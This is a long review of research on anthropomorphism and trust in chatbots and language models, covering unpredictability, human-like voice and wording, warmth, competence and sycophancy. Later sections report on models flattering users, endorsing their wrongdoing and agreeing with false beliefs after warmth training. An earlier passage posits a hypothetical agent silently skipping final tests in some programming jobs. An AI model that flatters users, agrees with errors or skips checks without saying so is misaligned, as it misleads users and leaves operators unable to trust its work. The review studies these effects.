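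The fifth study dealt with the problem by changing the observers' motivation rather than the machine. Sixty-three people watched six short videos of a robot called R1, each of which stopped before the end. In one, R1 was putting dishes away. In another, a person hit it. Everyone then read two possible endings, for example that R1 would strike back or that it would retract. Half the participants had to choose one, and earned a dollar for each correct choice. All the participants rated R1's mind before seeing how the videos ended.

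Participants who were paid to predict gave R1 higher ratings for mind, even though both groups had watched it do the same things. This is the best evidence that the wish to predict matters in itself. However, the study cannot separate the effect of the money from that of having to choose. The paid group also rated R1 slightly higher on qualities unrelated to mind, especially efficiency, and the statistical test did not show that the increase was specific to mind. Perhaps people who watch a robot closely are more impressed by it in general.

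### Feeling able to predict

If people see minds in things to make them predictable, doing so should make those things *seem* more predictable. The last study tested this with 42 people, who watched videos of a puppy, a robot with a face, the Clocky alarm clock and some moving geometric shapes. They wrote a short essay about each, treating two as human-like and describing the other two objectively, as a behaviourist would. They then rated how well they understood each one and could predict its behaviour.

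People felt more able to understand and predict something after describing it in human terms than after describing it in behaviourist terms. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation and only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. No comparison group wrote without instructions, so the human description may have increased people's confidence, or the behaviourist one may have reduced it, since most people have little practice at describing a puppy without mentioning what it wants.

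The study also did not test whether anyone's predictions were right, and Waytz and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived rather than actual efficacy. They still suggest that anthropomorphism could help people deal with unfamiliar technology, and cite research in which human-like interfaces held users' attention better. That may be true of someone who would otherwise avoid a device, but it doesn't follow that the person can tell when the device will fail.

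### An evolved readiness to detect agents

A rival explanation starts from the cost of mistakes. A person who hears a rustle in the grass and wrongly suspects a predator wastes a little energy, but one who wrongly blames the wind may be killed. If a needless escape costs F and ignoring a real predator costs M, then running away is worthwhile whenever the probability of a predator is higher than

$$\frac{F}{F + M}$$

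If ignoring a predator does 99 times as much harm as running from a false alarm, it makes sense to run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. Natural selection could therefore have favoured people who detect agents too readily, a tendency known as *hyperactive agency detection*. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie and the psychologist Justin Barrett developed versions of this account to explain belief in gods and spirits.

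Under both explanations, strange events should make people think of minds, but different factors should strengthen or weaken the effect. If people detect agents automatically, danger and lifelike cues should matter most, and paying people for correct predictions should make little difference. If people think of minds because they want to predict what the machine will do, payment should matter, and a good mechanical explanation should reduce the effect by giving them another way to make sense of the machine. The R1 study supports this second explanation. The scans also support it, but more weakly, because unpredictable gadgets did not produce extra activity in the region that responds to lifelike movement.

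For a cleaner test, researchers could show people the same erratic machine and teach half of them a simple rule that predicts its behavior. If the wish to predict drives the effect, those who learn the rule should see less of a mind in the machine. If automatic detection drives the effect, their first impressions should hardly change. The two processes could also work together, with people quickly forming an impression of an agent and keeping it longer when they have no other explanation for the behavior.

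Agency detection seems less suited to chatbots. It explains why a person who hears a noise in the dark thinks someone is there, but a chatbot user already knows what produced the text and is trying to work out why the chatbot produced it.

### From gadgets and robots to language models

Language models have several features that could produce the same effect. The same prompt can yield different answers, much as Clocky might either run away or jump. The causes of a reply are mostly hidden, because a user cannot see the training or, usually, the instructions the company added to the conversation. Failures can also be sudden, as when an agent finishes a difficult program and then gives the wrong name for the file it saved. An operator deciding whether to leave an agent alone for an hour has a strong reason to predict what it will do, like the participants who earned a dollar for each correct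 guess.

The idea that these features lead people to see a mind is extrapolated from research on gadgets and robots. Waytz and colleagues published their studies twelve years before ChatGPT came out, and the only machine participants conversed with could answer just yes or no. Language models write fluent sentences, which may suggest a mind even when the answers are consistent. An experimenter could test the effect of unpredictability separately by giving everyone equally fluent replies and varying only whether the model gave the same answer when asked twice.

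Findings do not always carry over even between kinds of robot study. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) reports three experiments on whether a robot's behaviour and researchers' descriptions of it changed how much mind people saw in it. The effects appeared in virtual settings but not when people met a real robot, a difference the paper attributes mainly to the setting. Chatbots also appear on screens, so they may be more like the virtual robots, but the result is a reason for caution in comparing chatbots with robots of either kind.

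The apparent cause of a failure may matter as well as its unpredictability. Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, studied reactions to failures by NAO robots, which are small humanoids. Observers attributed more agency, and somewhat more responsibility, to a robot that seemed not to have tried than to one that seemed unable to do the task. A chatbot that writes half a report and adds "the rest follows the same pattern" looks as if it hasn't tried, while one that prints garbled characters looks broken. If the robot result carries over to chatbots, users will see more of a mind behind the unfinished report, even if both replies are equally unexpected.

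### What this means for operators

People can see a mind in an unpredictable machine without trusting it. Those who saw more mind in the unpredictable gadgets also thought them less efficient. The greater risk is that explaining a machine's behavior by motives makes operators feel they understand it, so they stop looking for the real cause of its failures. In He and colleagues' experiment, people predicted GPT-4o's choices based on what humans would do, and their predictions were far off.

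Suppose that an agent skips the final tests in 20 out of every 100 programming jobs, and that nothing the operator can see predicts which ones. The operator decides that the agent skips tests when it is bored, and so checks only the 20 most tedious jobs. On average, 4 of these will have skipped tests, no better than if the operator had chosen 20 jobs at random, and the operator will miss the other 16. The boredom theory is right about 68 of the 100 jobs, while someone who assumed that the agent always ran the tests would be right about 80.

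The operator may not notice this, because each of the 4 failures they find seems to confirm the theory and they never look at the other 16. They could find out by also checking some jobs that the theory predicts are safe. If the agent does skip tests more often on tedious jobs, the theory will help the operator find failures, even if the agent can't be bored.

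## How human-like wording and voice affect trust

Unpredictable behaviour is one reason people see a mind in a machine. Designers can also encourage this impression on purpose by giving a chatbot a voice, a name or a friendly manner. Many researchers worry that this makes users too trusting. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), for example, lists human-like language as the most basic way a model's characteristics contribute to over-reliance.

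The worry is that human-like cues make people see a system as more human and accept more wrong answers. Most experiments that tested the first claim found at least a small effect, but few researchers have tested the second.

### A voice and the word "I"

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of voice and first-person wording on 2,165 adults in the United States. Each participant put 20 ready-made questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to what looked like a language model but gave scripted replies. About half the participants also heard a synthetic female voice read the replies aloud. Separately, about half saw answers that began "Here's what I found", while the rest saw "Here's what the system found".

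After each answer, participants rated its accuracy and the risk of relying on it if it were wrong, and said whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end, they rated the system's overall trustworthiness and scored its human-likeness on five scales with a combined maximum of 25.

The voice raised the human-likeness score by about 0.7 points. It also made people rate the answers as more accurate, though this effect was smaller for medication and careers. It had no overall effect on perceived trustworthiness, perceived risk or people's intention to check the answers.

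The word "I" had even less effect, making no difference to human-likeness or overall trustworthiness. People who saw it rated the medication answers as more accurate and less risky, but the career answers as less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" makes a system sound like an expert on drugs but more subjective about careers. They also suggest that participants may have stopped noticing an opening phrase that they saw 20 times.

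People who gave the system a higher human-likeness score also rated it as much more trustworthy. But this doesn't show that one impression caused the other, especially as the human-likeness score already included something close to trust, since one of its five scales ran from "incompetent" to "competent".

The scripted answers were also all correct, as far as the researchers knew, so participants who rated them as more accurate after hearing the voice were closer to the truth. The experiment can't show whether a voice would also make wrong answers more convincing.

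### Differences between generations

*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes data from 1,485 of the same participants, chosen so that four generations had similar numbers. Because it reuses existing data, the analysis doesn't count as a second experiment.

In this smaller group, the voice raised human-likeness by about half a point out of 25 and the odds of a higher accuracy rating by about 25%. Someone with an even chance of rating an answer at least "mostly accurate" would therefore have about a 55% chance if they also heard it. The effect was similar in every generation, and the use of "I" again made no difference.

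The generations did differ in their ratings of the system as a whole. The table compares each with the average of all four.

| Generation | Age | Human-likeness | Overall trustworthiness | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 18–26 | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Millennials | 27–42 | Higher | About average | Higher |
| Gen X | 43–57 | About average | Higher | Higher |
| Baby Boomers | 58–77 | Higher | About average | Lower |

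Gen Z rated the system's human-likeness about 1.1 points below the average, twice the effect of adding a voice. Baby Boomers saw the system as more human-like than average but rated its answers as less accurate, so people who see a system as human-like don't always believe it more.

Older participants were also more likely than younger ones to say they would check answers about health and medication, and less likely to say so about cooking, travel and careers. Cohn and colleagues point out that older people are more likely to have an illness or take several medicines, so a wrong answer about health could do them more harm.

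The paper suggests that Gen Z is warier because young adults know more about AI's errors, but it did not measure participants' experience with AI. The data also come from a single period, so they can't show whether today's young adults will become more trusting as they age.

### Friendly delivery of false health advice

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a conversational style makes false information more believable. They told 477 participants that the study was a test of a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list and received a false answer in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. One answer claimed that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

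Participants found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar explain this with what they call the *negative machine heuristic*, a mental shortcut by which people assume that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgments and cannot detect emotions. The conversational style made people less likely to think this way, and so more likely to trust the answer. On this account, users trust a chatbot more when they stop thinking of it as a machine with these limits, even if they don't believe it has feelings.

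Every answer was false, so the experiment can't show whether the style made people worse at telling true from false. The style may have made any answer more believable, including a correct one.

Liao and Sundar also tested four versions of a verification tool:

- no tool at all
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that users had to click before they could continue
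- a button that they could click if they wanted to check the answer

The buttons let users check whether evidence supported the answer. McVerry reports that the icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. When clicking was optional, nearly half did so.

People who choose to check an answer may already doubt it, so checking may not be what lowered their trust. The required button avoids this problem because everyone has to click it. But the optional button is closer to ordinary use, and more than half the people who had one did not check false medical advice, even though checking took one click.

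### Experiments in which trust did not rise

The largest experiment on human-like design found no overall effect on trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States to chat freely with GPT-4o, in their own languages, about everyday subjects such as food.

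The researchers varied two sets of chatbot features. The presentation features were a name, a human emoji, an informal tone and replies that varied in speed and length. The social features were warmth, empathy, follow-up questions and adapting to the user's style. The researchers chose these features after asking 1,100 people in an earlier study what made a chatbot seem human or not. About a third of those people mentioned how well the conversation flowed, which was the most common answer.

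On a five-point scale, people rated the version with both sets of features about 0.4 points more human-like than the version with neither. They also sent it more messages, by a quarter of a standard deviation.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust with a game that had real rewards, in which participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI. In such games, the partner can return some of the points or keep them. The amounts entrusted to the most and least human-like versions were almost identical (*d* = 0.002), and a further test ruled out a difference larger than a fifth of a standard deviation. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and intelligence did not change either, which the researchers think may be why trust didn't.

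This is good evidence that a human-like design does not always increase trust. But the game tests whether people expect the chatbot to return their points, and someone might expect that and still doubt what it says about medicines.

The results also varied by country. In Brazil, human-like design increased self-reported trust and the wish to use the AI again. In Japan, the version with human-like presentation but no extra sociability reduced both. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people in Japan, who are used to human-like machines, may be quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic.

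These national results are weak evidence. Each version had only about 100 users per country. The researchers compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons, and about five of those would look significant by chance even if the design had no effect. The most human-like version also did not significantly raise human-likeness ratings in Japan, Egypt or India, so Japanese users may not have been reacting to a chatbot that seemed more human.

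In a study for the Dutch research organisation TNO, *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt tested a more serious situation. They showed 606 people a two-minute video in which a first responder asks a chatbot about a burning building. The chatbot used either human-like or machine-like wording. The human-like wording raised human-likeness ratings from 2.86 to 3.09 on a five-point scale, but average trust differed by only about 0.03 on a seven-point scale. The wording did not significantly change what people thought they would do next, such as sending a team into the building.

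Viewers also remembered slightly fewer details from the human-like version, possibly because it used more words. Kellij and Kerstholt acknowledge that watching someone else's conversation may have weakened the effect on trust.

Smaller experiments have produced mixed results. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies from 2023 to mid-2025, four of which were experiments on human-like features. In one, a mismatch between an agent's voice and its appearance had no effect on trusting behaviour. In another, human-like explanations did no better than other explanations. In a third, describing an adviser in human terms affected whether people took its advice, but the effect appeared only when the researchers controlled for how competent the adviser seemed.

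In the fourth study, warmth led to more trust than competence when the chatbot was human-like, but less when it was machine-like.

Klein (2025), in *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, carried out a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments, on text chatbots because it was still unclear whether and when making them more human-like works.

### People who already use voice assistants

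In surveys of regular users, human-likeness is linked to trust. In one survey described by Abramson and colleagues, people who saw their virtual assistant as more human-like also trusted its integrity more.

Andrew Chen of the University of Kansas and his colleagues surveyed 277 users of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa about security, as KU News reports in *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*. Users who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Human-likeness was not directly linked to perceived risk. Chen thinks users can't easily judge the technology behind the voice, so they go by how comfortable it makes them feel.

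This explanation is plausible, but a survey can't establish it. Someone who already likes Alexa may rate it as friendlier, more human and safer. People who disliked their assistants may have stopped using them, so a survey of users would miss them. Perceived security risk also differs from trust in answers. A person may worry that a smart speaker is recording them and still believe its weather forecast.

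### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things as trust. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates scepticism about an answer, checking it, and relying on it. A cue may affect one of these but not the others. In the 2024 experiment, for example, the voice raised accuracy ratings without changing people's intention to check.

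People's reported trust can also differ from their behavior. Of the 33 studies that Abramson and colleagues reviewed, 24 measured trust only by asking participants about it. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people found a language-model search tool more satisfying than ordinary search even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

The number of participants matters too, because the effects are small. An experiment that compares two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about

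$$d \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of people in each group. The studies of human-like features in Abramson and colleagues' review had an average of 197 participants. With two equal groups, that is enough to detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

The voice in the 2026 analysis raised accuracy ratings by only about 0.12 standard deviations, by the usual conversion from odds. An experiment that asked each person for a single rating would need about 2,200 people to detect an effect that small, so a null result from 200 people is weak evidence against one. Even the cross-national experiment ruled out only differences larger than 0.2, so its result is compatible with an effect as small as the voice's.

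The setting also differed. In a scripted exchange, the researchers know exactly which cue they changed. Instructions to a live model may change more than the intended cue, and in the cross-national experiment the human-like versions also produced more text. However, participants in the scripted study had no personal reason to care about the answers.

None of the main experiments described here followed people beyond a single session. People who use the same chatbot every day may stop noticing its friendly manner or become attached to it. They also have more chances to catch its mistakes.

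### Do the cues make people accept wrong answers?

Two of these experiments gave people deliberately wrong answers. Liao and Sundar measured whether people believed those answers, while Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, measured whether people chose them.

In one study, 199 people answered six difficult multiple-choice questions with access to a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot's first answer was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. For example, it might say that Asian elephants were the first animals other than primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, when the correct answer was bottlenose dolphins.

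About half the participants used a neutral chatbot. The rest used a warm one, which rewrote the neutral answers with emojis and emotional words, began with "Amazing question!" and offered to explore the subject further. Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

When the chatbot was wrong, users of the warm version had about twice the odds of choosing its answer (*p* = 0.03). This is the most direct evidence that a friendly style can lead people to accept errors. But users of the warm version did not get significantly fewer questions right. Both results are possible because each question had three wrong options, so a person could switch from another wrong answer to the chatbot's without becoming less accurate.

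Warmth did not clearly affect how often participants checked the chatbot's answers either. That depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. People who knew more about AI and chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, so experience may offer some protection against its errors.

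Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases over-reliance. However, it also nearly doubled the odds of agreement when the chatbot was right, a result that just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). To find out whether people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, we can compare the two effects:

$$\text{discrimination} = \ln(\text{odds of agreeing when right}) - \ln(\text{odds of agreeing when wrong})$$

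The warm style added 0.66 to the first term and 0.72 to the second, so discrimination fell by only 0.06. Both estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that warmth made people more willing to agree with the chatbot in general and barely changed their ability to spot its errors.

How much harm this does depends on how often the chatbot is right. As a made-up example, suppose users of a neutral chatbot accept 70% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With the changes Yazan and colleagues estimated, a warm version would raise these figures to about 82% and 58%. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, then over 100 questions its users would accept about 11 more correct answers and 1 more wrong one. If it is right only half the time, they would accept about 6 more correct answers and 9 more wrong ones.

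## Which attributed qualities go with trust

A chatbot that opens with "Amazing question!" may seem friendlier, cleverer or more capable of feeling to a user. An experiment that only compares a warm chatbot with a neutral one can't show which of these impressions led the user to accept an answer, so some researchers have measured the impressions separately and others have varied them one at a time.

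### Attributed intelligence and attributed feeling

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked whether people who see more of a mind in ChatGPT also take more of its advice. They registered their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis later. They recruited 500 people in the United States in the summer of 2024 and kept 410, mainly excluding people who failed attention checks.

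Each participant did two tasks in random order. One was a quiz of 40 questions such as "Which country has a larger population: Colombia or Germany?" After answering, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The choices actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, so the researchers knew how accurate the advice was. It was right about 62% of the time, close to the accuracy of the participants' first answers.

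In the other task, participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states on a scale from 1 to 100. Ten concerned intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, and ten concerned experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. Participants also rated ChatGPT's consciousness. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience, and 43% of participants gave consciousness the lowest rating.

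When the advice conflicted with their own answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched more often, by roughly 3 percentage points for every 10 points on the scale. Those who attributed more experience to it, such as feelings, switched less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional system to be volatile or biased. The size of this second effect is hard to state because it seemed to be smaller among people who also considered ChatGPT intelligent.

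People who thought ChatGPT might be conscious were no more likely to take its advice. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10), with strong evidence against a positive one. But these people said they trusted ChatGPT's advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), so a researcher who used only a questionnaire would have concluded that they relied on it more.

Taking the advice did not make participants more accurate, as their final answers were right 63% of the time, much the same as before. Those who happened to get a more accurate adviser did not follow it more often or rate ChatGPT as more intelligent. Their ratings seem to reflect what they already believed more than how it performed in the quiz, though 40 questions may be too few for anyone to notice how accurate their adviser was.

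### What the correlation leaves open

People may have taken the advice because they thought ChatGPT was intelligent, or taking the advice may have led them to rate it as more intelligent, since someone who has just deferred to an adviser 12 times has a reason to call it intelligent. The random order of the tasks gives a partial check. Average intelligence ratings were 60 among people who did the quiz first and 58 among those who did it second, so the quiz did not raise ratings much overall. It could still have raised them for people who switched often and lowered them for people who didn't.

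Limited knowledge of the subject could also produce both results. A person who knows little geography may defer to almost any adviser and also be impressed by anything that seems to know the population of Colombia.

The opposite signs rule out general enthusiasm for AI as the whole explanation. If enthusiasm explained everything, enthusiasts would rate ChatGPT highly for feelings as well as intelligence, and both ratings would go with taking more advice. A manager could use intelligence ratings to guess which employees will accept a model's advice, even without knowing why they accept it. But the manager could not assume that changing those employees' opinions of the model would change how they used it. Testing that requires an experiment that changes their opinions.

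### Varying warmth, competence and empathy

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) used hidden instructions to change how Gemini 2.0, a Google model, behaved as a chatbot. Their 115 participants, whose average age was 21, had 18 exchanges each with the model, more than 2,000 in all. For 58 participants, the instructions set the model's warmth and competence at a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the other 57, they set its cognitive empathy (working out what another person thinks or feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling).

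Each participant rated all nine combinations of levels on seven-point scales. The table shows how ratings changed from the minimal to the maximal level.

| Quality varied | Change in human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Not significant | +2.3 |
| Warmth | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Affective empathy | +0.5 | Not significant |

Competence had almost four times as much effect on trust as warmth did, but it did not make the chatbot seem significantly more human, so people can trust a chatbot much more without anthropomorphising it more. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human but no more trustworthy. Cognitive empathy increased trust more, perhaps because a reply that correctly identifies a user's problem is some evidence that the advice will fit it.

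Most of the gains in trust came from avoiding the lowest level of competence or warmth. Raising a chatbot's competence from minimal to medium added 2.0 of the 2.3 points, while raising its warmth from medium to maximal did not significantly increase trust.

Participants had good reason to distrust the least competent version, because the researchers had instructed it to be less capable and coherent, so the effect of competence is not evidence of over-trust. Participants also saw nine versions in quick succession, which made the differences easier to notice than they would be to someone using one chatbot. Kadambi and colleagues report that personal topics such as relationship advice amplified the effects, but topic explained little of the variation in ratings, and no difference between two topics remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

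### Presenting models as companions

People also form impressions of language models from what they hear about them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 470 American adults one of three short videos or no video. One video described language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another described them as tools and explained what they are good for. The third presented them as companions with intentions of their own.

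Participants then rated models' mental capacities, 40 in all, on a seven-point scale. Those who had seen the companion video gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities (5.0, compared with 4.5 for everyone else) and emotional capacities (2.2, compared with 1.6). Ratings for bodily capacities, such as feeling tired, did not change. But people who saw the companion video trusted models' output less than those who saw the tool video (4.3, compared with 4.8).

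In August 2025, nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the videos to 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. The participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, one answer said that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then added that diving in the area was completely banned.

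The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacities to models, but it did not significantly change how often they gave the same answer as Theta. The rate was 77% after the companion video, 74% after the tool video and 76% with no video. Contradictions in Theta's answers reduced agreement much more, from 85% to 62%. People who had seen the machine video agreed with only 57% of the self-contradictory answers.

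The companion video raised cognitive and emotional ratings by about the same amount. If attributed intelligence encourages reliance and attributed feeling discourages it, as the ChatGPT quiz suggests, the two effects could have cancelled each other out. The experiment didn't test this, and the result would look the same if neither impression affected reliance.

### Trust in models that agree

Competence is usually a good reason to trust an adviser, but agreement is a poor one. Researchers call a model *sycophantic* if it agrees with or flatters its users excessively. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes someone who asked whether it was wrong to leave their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. GPT-4o answered no and called the intention to clean up "commendable". The most popular human reply pointed out that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their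 rubbish home.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three preregistered experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, to test how this affects users.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that an online community had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that either defended or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. One version of the model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had instructions to treat them as the opposite (preprint of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

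The researchers measured two kinds of trust. *Performance trust* is the belief that a system is capable and dependable, and *moral trust* is the belief that it is truthful and means well. The table compares the agreeable version with the critical one in the first imagined-dispute experiment and in the live chats.

| Measure | Imagined dispute | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
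| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Perceived quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Performance trust | +6% | +8% |
| Moral trust | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |

The agreeable replies also affected what participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement.

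A friendly manner made much less difference than agreement. Cheng and colleagues rewrote some of the replies in the tone of a close friend, but this did not significantly affect how right people felt, their performance trust or their wish to return. In another experiment, participants who were told that a person had written the reply trusted the adviser more, but replies labelled as AI changed participants' views of the dispute just as much. People can therefore rate an adviser as less trustworthy and still be influenced by it.

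These results compare agreement with criticism, so they can't show how much people reward agreement and how much they punish criticism. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but participants often read them as approval. The live chats also had no independent judge. The critical model condemned everyone, including people who may have behaved well, so its verdicts were not necessarily more accurate.

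Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, added an ordinary chatbot to the comparison and used a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. They assigned 200 people to discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions: one with no special instructions, an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one that was mildly sycophantic, and one that was strongly sycophantic.

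Naveed and Fain also tested the four versions on questions about common misconceptions, with a simulated user who kept pushing for a wrong answer. The objective version gave the right final answer 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60%, the mildly sycophantic one 45% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. But participants trusted the objective version less than the ordinary one, rating it 3.7 out of 5 compared with 4.3. They also found it the least respectful and least satisfying of the four.

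Neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the ordinary model. This suggests that part of the effect in the earlier experiments came from people marking down a model that criticised them. However, the ordinary model already took users' side between 72% and 80% of the time when they stated their opinions on disputed questions, so making it more sycophantic may have added little.

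Participants discussed opinions and never saw the accuracy test, so they did not knowingly choose a less accurate model. They may also have disliked the objective version's way of disagreeing more than the disagreement itself.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies ranging from critical to "hyper-sycophantic" and found that trust and perceived competence did not rise steadily with flattery. It suggests that moderate support may have helped because the AI still seemed capable of analysis. In most conditions, the most flattering replies did not seem the warmest.

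### Training models to be warm

A warm manner is more of a concern if it also changes a model's answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether it does in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 conversations with people so that they sounded warmer but kept the same content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version.

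The models answered questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points, although the paper's abstract highlights increases of 10 to 30 points.

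The gap between warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote:

| User's message | Extra errors from the warm model, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A question alone | 7.4 |
| A question with admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| A question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A question with a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A question with a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

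In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees.

Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure whether people trusted the warm models more. But if warmth slightly raises trust and slightly lowers accuracy, both effects widen the gap between the accuracy users expect and the accuracy they get. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right and its user expects 85%. If warmth training cuts its accuracy to 73% and its friendlier manner raises the user's expectation to 88%, the gap grows from 5 percentage points to 15.

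Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on "cold" versions of the same conversations. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on one of them.

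In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth causes the loss of accuracy. They trained three small models on a larger set of conversations from the same public collection, using either the original replies or warm rewrites. The original replies often reduced accuracy as much as the warm ones. One model's accuracy on common falsehoods fell from 74% to 65% with either version. Another's accuracy on general knowledge fell from 49% to 35% with the original replies, but only to 44% with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the harm came from training on chatty conversations that did not resemble the test questions.

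The two teams used different controls, which may explain part of the disagreement. Cold replies are direct and concise, so training a model on them might improve its accuracy enough to hide damage from the training process itself. The original replies don't have this problem, but Shi and colleagues used them only on small models, with almost ten times as many conversations. To settle the matter, someone would need to train the same large models on all three versions of the replies.

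Experiments that use only instructions avoid the problem because they involve no training. Shi and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm at all times cut its accuracy on general knowledge from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm only about emotional matters avoided the loss. But the instruction to be warm at all times improved a small Llama model's mathematics, perhaps because the detailed wording also helped it to reason. Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructions had smaller and less consistent effects than training. Warmth can therefore make a model less accurate, but the effect depends on the model, the task and the method, and developers may be able to avoid the loss. Neither team tested the leading models of late 2026.

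### Trust in facts and the wish to return

Much of this evidence fits a model in which seeming competent leads people to trust a chatbot's facts, and seeming warm makes them want to come back and confide in it. In the Gemini experiment, competence had by far the largest effect on trust. Warmth did more than competence to make Gemini seem human, and also made people feel closer to it. In the ChatGPT quiz, attributing more intelligence to ChatGPT was associated with taking its advice.

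But warmth also affects trust in facts. When researchers varied warmth and competence separately, warmth still raised trust in Gemini by 0.6 points. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people were more likely to choose wrong answers when the chatbot was warm, even though it only reworded the neutral chatbot's replies.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreement with users increased their wish to use the model again by 13%, while a friendly tone had no significant effect. Many people would call both of these "warm", but a chatbot can show either without the other, for example by telling a user in a friendly tone that they were wrong.

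There is even less evidence on confiding. These experiments asked people how close they felt to a chatbot or whether they would use it again, but neither measure shows what they would tell it. Over longer periods, agreeable chatbots may also change how people feel about talking to friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people on how agreeable AI affects their relationships. If talking to friends starts to feel like hard work, a user may return to the chatbot without trusting it more than before.

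Agreement is the hardest result to fit into the model, because it raised performance trust about as much as moral trust. This may be because people judge an adviser's competence by whether it reaches the conclusion they already hold. Someone sure they behaved well will think a chatbot that takes their side has assessed the facts correctly. Participants often described the agreeable models as "objective" or "fair", and those who saw the adviser as more objective were also more influenced by its agreement.

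## What happens when signs of error and doubt are removed

In the Gemini experiment, competence raised trust much more than warmth did, and a chatbot can look competent just by making no visible mistakes. People do react to mistakes they can see, and they agreed with the fictitious model Theta far less often when its answers contradicted themselves. Chen and colleagues also cite research by Kim and colleagues in which people were more sensitive to whether a model's answers were consistent than to whether they were correct.

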